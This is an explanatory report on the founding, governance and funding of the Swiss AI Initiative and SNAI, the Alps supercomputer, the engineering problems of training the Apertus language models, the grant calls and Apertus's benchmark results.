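# The Swiss AI Initiative, the Swiss National AI Institute and the Alps supercomputer

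## How the initiative and the institute were founded, governed and funded

The Swiss AI Initiative is a research programme that builds large artificial intelligence models and publishes them openly. ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, launched it in December 2023. Their joint institute, the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), has operated it since 2024. The programme trains its models on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano that weather forecasters and many other scientists also use. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), a unit of ETH Zurich, runs Alps.

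The initiative mainly produces foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. Language models like those behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. Training one takes a huge number of simple calculations, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do in parallel. Alps has 10,752 GPUs, each packaged with a general-purpose processor in a module that Nvidia sells as the GH200. The initiative allocates computing time in GPU hours. A hundred GPUs running for a day use 2,400 GPU hours.

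The Swiss AI Initiative aims to make its models fully open, which means releasing the training data, code and methods along with the trained parameters, or weights. When a developer releases only the weights, other people can run and adapt the model but can't inspect what went into it. The initiative's best-known product is Apertus, a multilingual language model first released in September 2025. Thilo Stadelmann, a professor of AI at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, described Apertus in Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland* as open "from training scripts to every single token" (a token is a fragment of a word).

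### From launch to institute

When the two universities announced the initiative on 4 December 2023, they promised researchers ten million GPU hours on Alps over the next twelve months but named no sum of money. That is equivalent to one GPU running at full load for more than 1,100 years, according to the launch statement, the EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*. All the GPUs on Alps running around the clock would deliver about 94 million GPU hours a year, so the promise came to roughly a tenth of the machine's capacity.

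Alps was not yet running, and the universities expected it to start in February 2024. The official inauguration was on 14 September 2024, and CSCS dates the start of production to January 2025 in *An engine for innovation and cutting-edge research in Switzerland* (2026). The initiative said in *Leveraging the world's most AI-capable supercomputer* that it planned to end its first phase in September 2024, so the whole phase was due to finish before production began.

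The founders mainly wanted AI models to be transparent and to avoid depending on a few companies. Jan Hesthaven, EPFL's provost, said everyone had to be able to understand how the models were trained, on what data, and how they arrive at their results. Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, argued that science had to take the lead "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations", because otherwise Switzerland could not guarantee independent research or its digital sovereignty. In its 2025 *Call for Large Grants*, the initiative warned that if a few private companies controlled a key technology, this could threaten its reliability, intellectual property, personal data, and the fit between AI and society's values. Wolfrum also said openly that the universities wanted to exploit an advantage, because computing hardware for AI was scarce worldwide and Switzerland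 was about to have a lot of it.

Cash was harder to obtain and had to come through the ETH Board, which directs and supervises the two universities and four federal research institutes of the ETH Domain. In *ERI Dispatch 2025–2028*, its response to the draft research budget for those years, the Board had asked the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, for a special dispatch on AI with its own funding. By March 2024, the ETH Domain instead faced cuts of around CHF 100 million a year from 2025, plus another CHF 100 million in 2025 alone. The Board acknowledged in *Planned cuts in the ETH Domain affect strategically important projects* (2024) that less money was available for the Swiss AI Initiative than it had first anticipated, but did not give the original figure.

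The Swiss Times' *ETH Zurich and EPFL establish new national AI institute* (2024) dates the announcement of the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) to 3 October 2024. By then the ETH Board had decided to allocate CHF 20 million to the initiative for 2025 to 2028, as it reported in *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. SNAI was to take over the initiative, develop the country's first national foundation model for language, and train specialists. The universities cited estimates that only a few hundred people in the world had the expertise to develop the largest models.

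The executive boards of ETH Zurich and EPFL approved the new institute. The Federal Council did not create it, and there is little sign that the Council wanted a national AI body. In May 2025, a parliamentary motion calling for a national AI strategy and a national competence centre received the Council's reply, which is reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Motion Christ (25.3288)*. The Council praised SNAI as an institute that ETH Zurich and EPFL support, but rejected any further bodies and structures. The word "national" in SNAI's name therefore seems to reflect the two universities' ambition more than a state mandate.

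### Who decides

The Scientific Steering Committee holds most of the power over the initiative. It appoints the scientific leads of the research areas, allocates resources and sets the strategic direction. ETH Zurich and EPFL have equal voting power on the committee. CSCS, which supplies the computing, has a non-voting observer, Joost VandeVondele.

The committee had six voting members as of July 2026, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization*. Ana Klimovic, Andreas Krause and Siddhartha Mishra represented ETH Zurich, and Martin Jaggi, Pascal Frossard and Antoine Bosselut represented EPFL. The earlier committee had the same members except Mishra and Frossard. Neither university can outvote the other, and the initiative's description of the committee includes no rule for breaking a tie. More than ten academic institutions take part in the programme, but only these two can vote.

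Three of the committee's first four voting members were also scientific leads, Klimovic for tools and infrastructure and Jaggi and Bosselut for advanced language models. They were therefore allocating resources among research areas that included their own. This is probably hard to avoid in a small country where few people have trained a large model, and nothing suggests that anyone abused it, but it only weakly separates those who allocate resources from those who receive them. The grant procedure introduced in 2025 helps somewhat, because outside international experts now review large proposals and a panel organised by SNAI assesses them. The call does not state who sits on the panel.

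At SNAI's founding, the universities chose the executive directors of their own AI centres to lead it jointly: Alexander Ilic from ETH Zurich and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche from EPFL. Each university fills half the places on the institute's supervisory, management and research bodies.

Both still appear to be in their posts, though the evidence is indirect. The EPFL AI Center's *Pioneering AI, transforming futures* listed Schwiderski-Grosche as executive director in May 2026. Ilic still headed the ETH centre at the end of 2025 and was on the Swiss AI Initiative's executive committee in July 2026. The committee's other member is Martin Rajman, who was EPFL's deputy coordinator in the first phase. Ilic is therefore the only person who appears in the leadership of both the programme and the institute.

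SNAI's legal status is unclear. The founding announcement covers co-leadership and equal staffing but does not state whether the institute is a legal person that can sign contracts or hold its own money. The initiative's home page, *3rd Large Project Call Now Open*, describes SNAI as "a partnership between the ETH AI Center and the EPFL AI Center", and those two centres hold the site's copyright. This suggests, but does not confirm, that SNAI is a joint arrangement between the centres and not a separate legal entity. The institute also appears to have published no statutes, list of supervisory board members or annual accounts.

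The Swiss Science Council, an independent body that advises the Federal Council, interviewed organisations in Switzerland and abroad about computing for research. In *Synergise. Strategise. Realise* (2026), it reported a perception that the initiative benefits the ETH Domain more than it serves the nation. Perceptions gathered in interviews are weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the distribution of votes. The council recommended that CSCS be governed in a way that ensures it serves researchers throughout Switzerland, and that the Federal Council appoint an independent board to plan the country's research computing.

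### The money

The EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* almost certainly counts one CHF 20 million grant to the initiative twice. It credits the creation of SNAI to "the investment of 20m", without naming a currency or donor, and two sentences later adds that the ETH Domain backs the initiative with CHF 20 million. Read literally, these are two sums, but every other account has only one. The ETH Board announced a single allocation of CHF 20 million, the initiative's home page mentions a single grant of that size, and Swissinfo has twice reported CHF 20 million until 2028.

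Swissinfo's *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, from November 2025, supplies the public estimates for the machine and its upkeep.

| Item | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Board grant to the initiative | CHF 20 million | total for 2025–2028 | ETH Board |
| Contributions from ETH Zurich and EPFL | no public figure | ongoing | ETH Board |
| Industry partnerships and donations | no public figure | ongoing | EPFL AI Center |
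| Alps | about CHF 100 million | one-off | Swissinfo |
| Management and energy | about CHF 10 million | per year | Swissinfo |

The estimate for Alps looks about right. According to CSCS's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025*, the centre invested CHF 133 million between 2022 and 2025, while it was building up Alps, and that total includes other equipment.

The estimate for management and energy looks too low. In 2025, CSCS as a whole spent CHF 10.3 million on energy, CHF 5.4 million on maintenance of hardware, licences and IT services, and CHF 21.8 million on staff. CSCS director Thomas Schulthess told Euronews (2024) that just keeping Alps running would cost CHF 15 to 20 million, presumably per year. Energy and maintenance together fall within that range, so his figure is the better one to use.

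Hardly any of this comes out of the CHF 20 million. CSCS had an income of CHF 65.6 million in 2025, including CHF 29.3 million from ETH Zurich and CHF 23 million from the ETH Board. The initiative is not listed by name in the accounts. The Confederation pays for the machine and the initiative's people through separate channels, and press reports of what Switzerland spends on its national AI programme include only the money for people.

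The grant comes to CHF 5 million a year over four years. Parliament authorised roughly CHF 11 billion for the ETH Domain over the same period, according to the *Federal Council's strategic objectives for the ETH Domain* from SERI, the federal secretariat for research. The grant is less than 0.2 percent of that. In 2025 about CHF 2 million of the grant money was available to pay staff on research projects, and applicants had to find matching funds. The initiative also employs a core team of engineers. It has not published how it divides the rest of the money.

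The computing time is worth more than the cash, and CSCS's prices make it possible to estimate by how much. *CSCS Business Model for Partnerships* (Fernandez, 2025) lists what CSCS charges per hour for a node. Each node has four GH200 modules, so dividing that price by four gives the price of a GPU hour. The initiative planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours in each of 2025 and 2026.

| CSCS tariff, from January 2025 | Per node-hour | Per GPU hour | 10 million GPU hours | 20 million GPU hours |
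|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subscription | CHF 2.85 | CHF 0.71 | CHF 7.1 million | CHF 14.3 million |
| Academic pay-per-use, largest volumes | CHF 4.07 | CHF 1.02 | CHF 10.2 million | CHF 20.4 million |
| Industry, largest volumes | CHF 10.18 | CHF 2.55 | CHF 25.5 million | CHF 50.9 million |

The subscription price fits best because CSCS designed it for institutions and large research teams. At that price, the initiative distributes computing worth CHF 7 to 14 million a year, compared with CHF 5 million in cash. A company buying the same hours at the industry rate would pay at least five times the annual cash grant.

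The subscription price can't be far from the true cost. CSCS sets its fees to recover what it spends on hardware, staff, maintenance, electricity and licences, while it provides floor space and the main cooling loops free of charge. A rough check also supports the price: if every GPU on Alps ran all year at CHF 0.71 an hour, the bill would be about CHF 67 million, and CSCS spent CHF 65.5 million in total in 2025. The match is partly luck, because no machine runs at full load all year and CSCS spends money on other things. At that price, Swiss taxpayers put at least CHF 12 million a year into the initiative, more than twice what the published grant suggests, before counting whatever the two universities add from their own budgets.

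The grant runs out in 2028. The Swiss Science Council took up the subject partly to consider whether public funding should continue from 2029 to 2032.

### Industry partners

Companies can also join SNAI. Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, endorsed the initiative at its launch and joined the institute as a strategic partner in May 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI Faster, Further, Together* lists Swisscom, the watchmaker Audemars Piguet, the private bank Julius Baer and Google as industry members. When the initiative's home page carried a call for proposals due in March 2026, it showed only Swisscom and Audemars Piguet, so Julius Baer and Google may have joined later.

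The benefits a company receives depend on its tier. According to *Industry Partnerships*, the Swiss AI Initiative offers small and medium-sized firms a community with meet-ups, teaching material and help using its freely available models. A member of SNAI gets a single contact person for both universities, a presence at their AI events, access to students and researchers through challenges and projects, and publicity. A strategic partner gets all of that plus a tailored multi-year agreement, which includes donations to fellowship programmes and a "research wallet", apparently a budget for joint research.

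Neither SNAI nor its partners have published the price of membership. Swisscom announced its membership without naming a sum. It wanted closer ties to research on large-scale generative AI and supercomputing, and promised to contribute its own AI platform and data expertise. The EPFL AI Center runs a separate partnership programme, to which Audemars Piguet also belongs. The programme's description lists benefits such as recruitment and priority access to events, but no fee.

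There are no published rules on how much influence a partner may have, but the structure sets some limits. Companies have no seat on the steering committee, so they cannot vote on research areas or computing time. The first grant call of 2025 allowed companies among the applicants but reserved the staff money for the ETH Domain. In the second call (EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*), small firms and start-ups that joined a project as additional partners could neither request nor use any resources. Partners are more likely to have influence through the research wallet, which the initiative describes as jointly coordinated, so a strategic partner presumably has a say in how its own money is spent.

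Google's membership fits poorly with the reasons the founders gave in 2023, since it is one of the handful of multinationals that dominate the field. According to the EPFL AI Center, the collaboration builds on money from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, and supports work on human-AI interaction, the evaluation of generative models, language, and climate and weather. Membership gives Google no vote and, as far as anyone has disclosed, no control over what the initiative publishes. But without knowing the fee or seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell how much the institute has come to rely on Google.

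## The Alps supercomputer and the training of Apertus

The 10,752 GH200 modules on Alps sit in 2,688 identical nodes, each a separate computer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied the machine and its internal network, Slingshot-11, which gives every GPU a link of 200 gigabits per second. Smaller groups of nodes have AMD processors, AMD GPUs or an older Nvidia GPU, the A100.

The machine has several kinds of storage, and much of the trouble with Apertus began there. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) lists 5 petabytes of fast flash storage and 100 petabytes of slower hard disks (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A separate 1-petabyte system holds users' home directories, and CSCS recently added another 10 petabytes of the same type. Most of the paper's authors are engineers at CSCS, Nvidia and HPE who worked on the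 training run, so the account is first-hand but not independent.

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. Alps reaches 434.9 petaflops, or 434.9 million billion calculations per second. It ranked eighth in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) and tenth in the June 2026 edition, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026) reports that Alps kept tenth place in November 2026. LineShine, the Chinese system in first place, is about five times as fast.

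The rank is a poor guide to what Alps can do for AI. The test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which many simulations need, while the Apertus team trained in a 16-bit format. Much AI hardware is also missing from the list. The November 2026 edition had 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and its compilers explained that much new hardware now goes into AI data centres instead. Coles and colleagues mention plans by countries and companies for sites with 100,000 GPUs, about nine times as many as Alps has.

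Alps drew 7.1 megawatts during the TOP500 test. At that rate, it would use about 62 gigawatt hours a year. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the technical report on Apertus (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), states that CSCS relies entirely on hydropower and cools its machines with water from Lake Lugano, all of which flows back into the lake.

### How CSCS divides one machine into several

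Weather forecasters, chemists and AI researchers need different software. On older supercomputers they all had to adapt to the same set-up and wait for a time slot. Netzwoche's *Mehr als ein Supercomputer* (2026) compares this to an airport with a single runway, and Alps to one with several runways and many terminals. CSCS achieves the separation with software that it calls versatile software-defined clusters, or vClusters. A vCluster looks to its users like a supercomputer of their own. CSCS sets one up in three layers:

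1. In the infrastructure layer, engineers label the nodes that belong together, and those nodes start up with a minimal operating system.
2. In the service layer, management software installs the packages, background programs and settings that a particular field needs.
3. In the user layer, CSCS adds the tools that researchers actually see. These include Slurm, a program that queues jobs and assigns nodes to them, and support for containers, which bundle an application with all the software it depends on.

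An engineer can move a node from one platform to another without changing any cables. The engineer manually changes the node's label in the first layer and triggers a reconfiguration in the second, which gives the node the other platform's software.

CSCS runs separate platforms for traditional simulations, for climate and weather, and for machine learning. The machine learning platform has two vClusters, Clariden and Bristen. Researchers train models on Clariden, which has GH200 nodes. During the Apertus campaign, they prepared data and tested models on Bristen, which had the older A100s. Clariden had about 1,500 nodes at that time, or 56 percent of the GH200 nodes on Alps.

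The vClusters are only partly separate. Each has its own nodes and software, but they all share the main file system, the Slingshot network and CSCS's internet connection. Several of the problems with Apertus arose in these shared parts.

### How full the machine is

The 10 to 20 million GPU hours that the initiative planned to distribute each year are 11 to 21 percent of the theoretical total of 94.2 million (10,752 chips for 8,760 hours). Its share of the available hours must be higher, because maintenance and breakdowns reduce that total. If 85 percent of the hours were available, for instance, the initiative would get 12.5 to 25 percent of them.

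These shares are hard to reconcile with the size of Clariden, which could deliver over 52 million GPU hours a year with 1,500 nodes. Either CSCS made Clariden smaller after Apertus was finished, or AI researchers use much more of Alps than the grants suggest, or both.

CSCS director Thomas Schulthess said in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that Alps has had no idle time since it opened. Demand for a new supercomputer usually grows until about the middle of its life, but Alps filled up almost at once. He attributed this to the AI boom and especially to the pre-training of Apertus, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. He gave no utilisation figure, and the head of a publicly funded centre has some incentive to say his machine is full. But his account is easy to believe, given that a single job occupies more than a third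 of the chips for weeks.

Demand for AI on Alps also comes from outside the initiative. Schulthess mentioned simulations in materials science, chemistry and astrophysics, and singled out weather forecasting. He was surprised by how quickly the national weather service MeteoSwiss and its European counterparts adopted AI. He said they soon developed products for daily use that produce remarkably better forecasts.

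If Alps really is full, any node that CSCS moves to an AI project is one that other scientists would otherwise have used.

### What the Apertus run used

Apertus was the largest job anyone had run on Alps by its release in September 2025. Preparations began in 2024. Pre-training lasted from March to early August 2025, first for the version with 70 billion parameters and then for the one with 8 billion. The larger version took about three months.

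During training, a model processes text in batches, predicts each next token and adjusts its parameters slightly after every batch. The 70-billion-parameter version needs at least 32 GPUs to have enough memory. The team therefore split each layer across the four GPUs of a node, spread successive layers over several nodes, and ran many copies of the model this way, each on different text. After each batch, all the copies must combine their adjustments before any can continue, so one slow node delays thousands of GPUs.

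The team started training the larger model on 2,048 GPUs. After 4.4 trillion tokens, it doubled the batch size and the number of nodes, bringing the total to 4,096 GPUs, or 38 percent of the GH200 chips on Alps. It had originally planned to train on 9 trillion tokens but extended this to 15 trillion.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured 723 tokens per second per GPU with all 4,096 GPUs running. They put the scaling efficiency at about 80 percent relative to a 32-GPU baseline, meaning that 128 times as many GPUs did the work about 102 times as fast. Communication between the GPUs accounts for much of the loss in efficiency.

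The published figures for the run are roughly consistent with each other. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU hours, which is close to the reported total of around 6 million. At that speed, the first 4.4 trillion tokens would take 34 days on 2,048 GPUs and the remaining 10.6 trillion would take 41 days on 4,096. The uninterrupted total of 76 days would leave about two weeks of a three-month run for slow periods, crashes and restarts.

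In the technical report, Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the figure of 6 million GPU hours an underestimate, because it leaves out the time lost to loading the model, early slowdowns, failures and downtime. They estimate that a realistic run with overheads would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU hours.

| Basis | GPU hours | Share of Alps's theoretical year | Energy at 560 watts per module |
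|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens at 723 tokens per second | 5.8 million | 6.1% | 3.2 GWh |
| Reported use of the main run | about 6 million | 6.4% | 3.4 GWh |
| 90 days on 4,096 GPUs | 8.8 million | 9.4% | 5.0 GWh |

The often-quoted energy figure of 5 gigawatt hours was calculated from the 90-day estimate and an assumed 560 watts per module, not metered. It covers only the GH200 modules and excludes storage, network and cooling. At CSCS's academic subscription price, the run would have cost between CHF 4 million and CHF 6 million.

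### What went wrong, and how the engineers fixed it

The model learned smoothly, without major jumps in its error, except during an experiment with 8-bit arithmetic late in the run. The experiment sped up training by about 26 percent, but after some 300 billion tokens the error rose sharply, and the team returned to the 16-bit format. The calculation also produced an invalid number once, probably because of faulty hardware, and the team recovered by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

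The machine caused far more trouble, and storage was one of the main reasons. The training text took up 63 terabytes in about 2,800 files. Thousands of processes read these files at once from a file system that other scientists were also using, so an unrelated job could slow Apertus down without warning. The engineers moved the training text and small temporary files to flash, which handles many quick reads well. They kept the checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, on hard disks, which suit large files written in one continuous stream.

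Training speed became much steadier after the move, but some of the problems came back with the 8-billion-parameter model. Although it runs on fewer nodes, it puts more load on storage because a smaller model processes text faster and so has to read more of it per second.

Converting the Apertus training text into tokens also affected other users. The job took only about 60 node hours, which is tiny by the project's standards, but it put so much load on the shared file system that other scientists temporarily had less access to it.

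The network had a subtler fault. Slingshot sorts traffic into classes so that bulk data doesn't delay urgent messages. The communication library libfabric was sending certain small control messages in the default class, where they got stuck whenever the network was congested. Performance got worse as the number of nodes grew. CSCS worked with its suppliers to trace the fault and corrected the library, which has included the fix since version 2.2.

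Other failures came from the design of the GH200, which combines CPU and GPU memory into one pool. The Linux operating system keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory, and on Alps it sometimes put them in GPU memory. It should have cleared them when the training program needed the space, but a bug prevented this. The program then ran out of memory, on different nodes each time, which made the cause hard to find. CSCS began emptying these caches before each job and used a node only if at least 90 percent of its GPU memory was available. The caches could still build up during a long job, and only a later version of Nvidia's driver solved the problem.

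Nodes also crashed during long jobs because of a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A developer had reported and fixed the bug in 2022, but the newest kernel validated for Alps in 2025 was still vulnerable. The engineers worked around it by adding the fix to Nvidia's driver. They also had to switch off a driver feature that moves frequently used data into GPU memory, because it constantly interrupted some processor cores.

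Many of these faults would hardly matter on a small system. One of Nvidia's software libraries occasionally crashed at start-up. Engineers struggled to reproduce the crash in tests, but it was almost certain to happen on the largest jobs. The effect of scale was clearer in a later stage of training, when two programs on the same node had about a 0.6 percent chance of randomly picking the same network port. On 256 nodes, the chance of at least one such clash was about 78 percent, assuming the risk on each node was independent.

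The engineers expected something to fail every few hours, so the training program saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or roughly every 24 minutes at full speed. A crash therefore set training back about 12 minutes on average, plus the time to restart. The engineers also kept spare nodes ready and had each job queue the next one.

Apertus researchers launched large-scale web crawls from CSCS, partly to check whether website owners had opted out of AI training. CSCS has an external connection of 400 gigabits per second, and internet providers received so many requests that the traffic resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site to knock it offline. If the providers had blocked CSCS's addresses, other scientists on Alps, including those whose research had nothing to do with AI, would have lost access to outside services they needed.

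Some delays were unrelated to computing. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling, and work on Apertus competed with work on entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

### What CSCS changed afterwards

CSCS has tightened its procedures and monitoring for web crawling. Most of the other changes are meant to catch problems earlier, and Coles and colleagues described several as still in development in 2026.

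One set of tools tests nodes immediately before a job starts and cancels the job if a node shows signs of trouble, such as overheating. Individual research teams had been writing their own tests of this kind. Another tool scores how fully a program uses the GPUs. Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* that the usual utilisation figure can mislead beginners because it measures how much of the time a GPU is busy, not how much of its capacity the program uses. CSCS is also building catalogues of ready-made monitoring data so that engineers facing a sudden slowdown don't have to start by collecting measurements.

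Bristen is moving from Slurm to Kubernetes, which many companies use to run online services. Slurm suits jobs that have a beginning and an end, but AI researchers also need services that run continuously, such as a trained model that answers queries.

### Compared with a dedicated AI cluster

Alps is worse than a dedicated cluster at keeping one very large job running steadily. Other users' work interferes with storage, and one group's mistake can endanger everyone's internet access. Schuppli and colleagues add that public centres have more limited resources than the leading commercial ones, which makes it harder to build and maintain everything that AI researchers want. The memory and driver bugs, however, came with the GH200 and its software, so a company that bought the same chips only for AI could have run into them too.

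The shared machine's main advantage is that CSCS can change how much of it each project gets. CSCS gave Apertus extra nodes to meet release deadlines and guaranteed it minimum progress when other urgent work occupied most of Alps. It could also postpone updates on the Apertus nodes while installing them elsewhere. When the run ended, many other scientists were waiting to use the chips. The owner of a dedicated cluster has to find another big model to train or leave expensive hardware idle.

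CSCS also had engineers who were used to tuning scientific software. When an unusual mathematical function in Apertus stopped the program from running with some software versions, they wrote a custom GPU routine for the function, then made the routine about 20 percent faster. CSCS retains that experience, and the partners have since trained a successor, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, on Alps.

Sharing Alps works well for training a model of this size but would not work for a much larger one. A run with ten times the computation would need about 60 million GPU hours at the same efficiency, nearly two thirds of what Alps could deliver in a year under perfect conditions. Most of the scientists who now use the machine would have to wait.

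## What the initiative researches and who gets computing time

ETH Zurich and EPFL first divided the programme into areas, called verticals and horizontals, and appointed people to lead them. Each vertical builds foundation models for one field, while the horizontals develop methods that every field can use. The initiative announced five of each but listed six horizontals, possibly because it counted the work on its own language model separately.

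| Verticals | Horizontals |
|---|---|
| Sciences | Fundamentals of foundation models |
| Health | Human-AI alignment |
| Education | Security, red teaming and privacy |
| Sustainability and climate | Large-scale multimodal models |
| First-person vision and robotics | Tools and infrastructure for scaling |
| | Advanced language models |

Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend, and red teaming means attacking it to find weaknesses. Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. First-person vision works with video from the viewpoint of a person or robot. Thirty scientific leads shared responsibility for the eleven areas.

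### Open calls

Since 2025 the initiative has distributed computing time through open calls, in which teams propose their own projects. Most of the earlier research areas remain as suggested topics. A new topic, the links between AI and democracy, covers media, law and public administration.

The Swiss AI Initiative's *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* (2026) describes two sizes of grant. Small projects get up to 32,000 GPU hours, enough to run about seven GPUs continuously for the grant's six months, with monthly reviews. Large projects request more than 500,000 GPU hours, enough to run 57 GPUs all year, and can apply twice a year. A project that needs 200,000 hours seems to fall between the two, although the calls for large projects are worded more loosely and may allow it.

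The rules for large projects changed considerably between 2025 and 2026.

| Call and deadline | Who can lead a project | Money for staff |
|---|---|---|
| First, March 2025 | Permanent or tenure-track researchers in the ETH Domain | About CHF 2 million for the year, at most CHF 1 million per project, with 50 percent matching funds |
| Second, September 2025 | Same | CHF 2 million in total, at most CHF 1 million per project |
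| Third, March 2026 | Same | Only exceptionally, up to CHF 200,000 |
| Fourth, September 2026 | Professors and senior researchers at any public research institution in Switzerland | Only exceptionally, if at all |

The last entry is uncertain. The EPFL AI Center describes the fourth call as covering computing only. The Swiss AI Initiative's submission site still offered up to CHF 200,000 in exceptional cases, but its heading referred to the third call, so the text may have been out of date.

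Outside experts still review the science. Applicants to the initiative's first call also had to show that their software already ran well on a few GH200 nodes. Successful teams were expected to use two thirds of their computing hours within six months. By the fourth call, two reviewers from CSCS were checking each project's readiness, efficiency and budget.

The wider eligibility partly addresses the complaint that the programme mainly serves the ETH Domain. But the initiative had largely stopped paying for staff by the time it admitted other universities. A cantonal university can now lead a project, but it has to find most of the people itself, including engineers with the skills to make good use of half a million GPU hours.

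The EPFL AI Center reported that the third call allocated 8.5 million GPU hours. That is 43 to 85 percent of the 10 to 20 million hours planned for all of 2026, and would cost about CHF 6 million at CSCS's academic subscription price. The fourth call closed on 14 September 2026, and the initiative does not appear to have announced the winners yet.

### Who has won grants

The Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects* lists 17 projects and probably predates the third call's awards. Three are about language models, three about health, three about the natural sciences, two about robotics and two about safety. Education, climate, multimodal learning and generative models have one each. No title is clearly about democracy.

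The first-named academic lead is from EPFL on ten projects and from ETH Zurich on five. The first-named leads of the other two are from the University of Zurich and the University of Cambridge, but ETH Zurich professors take part in both. Seven projects include a current voting member of the steering committee, and five of the six voting members take part in at least one. Some may have won their grants before they joined the committee, but the overlap is large for a body that allocates the resources.

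The list does not give GPU hours, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the total goes to Apertus. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledged that people disagree about how the initiative allocates its computing time.

Companies occasionally get computing time too. GGBA's *Western Switzerland steps up support for AI-driven innovation* reports that Neurosoft Bioelectronics won a grant to train on Alps.

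### What Apertus contains

Swisscom (2025) announced the release of the first Apertus models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Each size had a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The team also published its training code, intermediate checkpoints, evaluation software and the scripts for rebuilding the training data.

The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it is not in English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used only openly available sources and respected robots.txt, a file in which website owners can tell crawlers to stay away. They also applied the opt-outs they found in January 2025 to copies of websites that others had collected years earlier. To stop the model from memorising text, they used a training method called Goldfish, which leaves some tokens out when calculating the model's error, so the model never learns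 a passage in full. In their tests, this largely prevented word-for-word recall even of texts that appeared 128 times in training.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). They continued training the existing models, the smaller on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion more. The new version accepts images and audio but produces only text. Separate software converts the images and audio into tokens, which the model processes together with words. It handles inputs of up to 262,144 tokens, four times as many as before, and has an optional thinking mode in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before answering.

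The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* is still licensed under Apache 2.0, but users now have to share their contact details and accept an acceptable-use policy to download it.

### How good it is

EPFL's technical report on version 1.5 compares the 70-billion-parameter model with OLMo, which is fully open, and with Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which have open weights only. All scores are percentages and were measured with thinking mode off.

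| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
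| GPQA (advanced science) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Global-MMLU (exams in many languages) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (facts about Switzerland) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Version 1.5 is much better than its predecessor, especially at mathematics, programming and following instructions. But Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, which have less than half as many parameters, beat it on every test in the table. Apertus does only slightly better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers. All three open-weight models do better than Apertus even on questions about Switzerland.

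Developers of fully open models have to do without some data, and Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that this affects performance. That can't fully explain Apertus's weaker performance, because OLMo 3.1 is also fully open and solved 79 percent of the problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The larger Apertus model solved 22 percent with thinking mode on. Apertus's stricter rules on data, its many languages or its later training stages could each explain part of the difference.

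The smaller Apertus compares better with models of its own size. It scored 87.1 percent on IFEval, ahead of 84.3 percent for Qwen3.5 9B, and also came first on two other instruction-following tests.

Languages are supposed to be the family's main strength. On the twelve multilingual and cultural tests listed in EPFL's report, the smaller model scores about six points below Qwen3.5 9B on average, and on Global-MMLU it scores 15 points below. The report understates the multilingual and cultural gap as two or three points, compared with 13 on English knowledge tests.

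The case for Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, is much stronger. Bilingual judges rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 77 out of 100, up from 52 for version 1.0. EuroLLM, a European model with 22 billion parameters, scored 3.5, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral, scored zero. The judges came from the team and its professional network, but the gap is too wide for any bias to matter much. Swiss German is harder. Apertus scored 34 for the Bernese dialect and 28 for the St. Gallen dialect, though its rivals scored even lower.

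Results for some other languages got worse. On an automatic measure of translation quality, the smaller model's score fell from 60 to 48 for English into Filipino and from 55 to 8 for English into Serbian in Cyrillic script.

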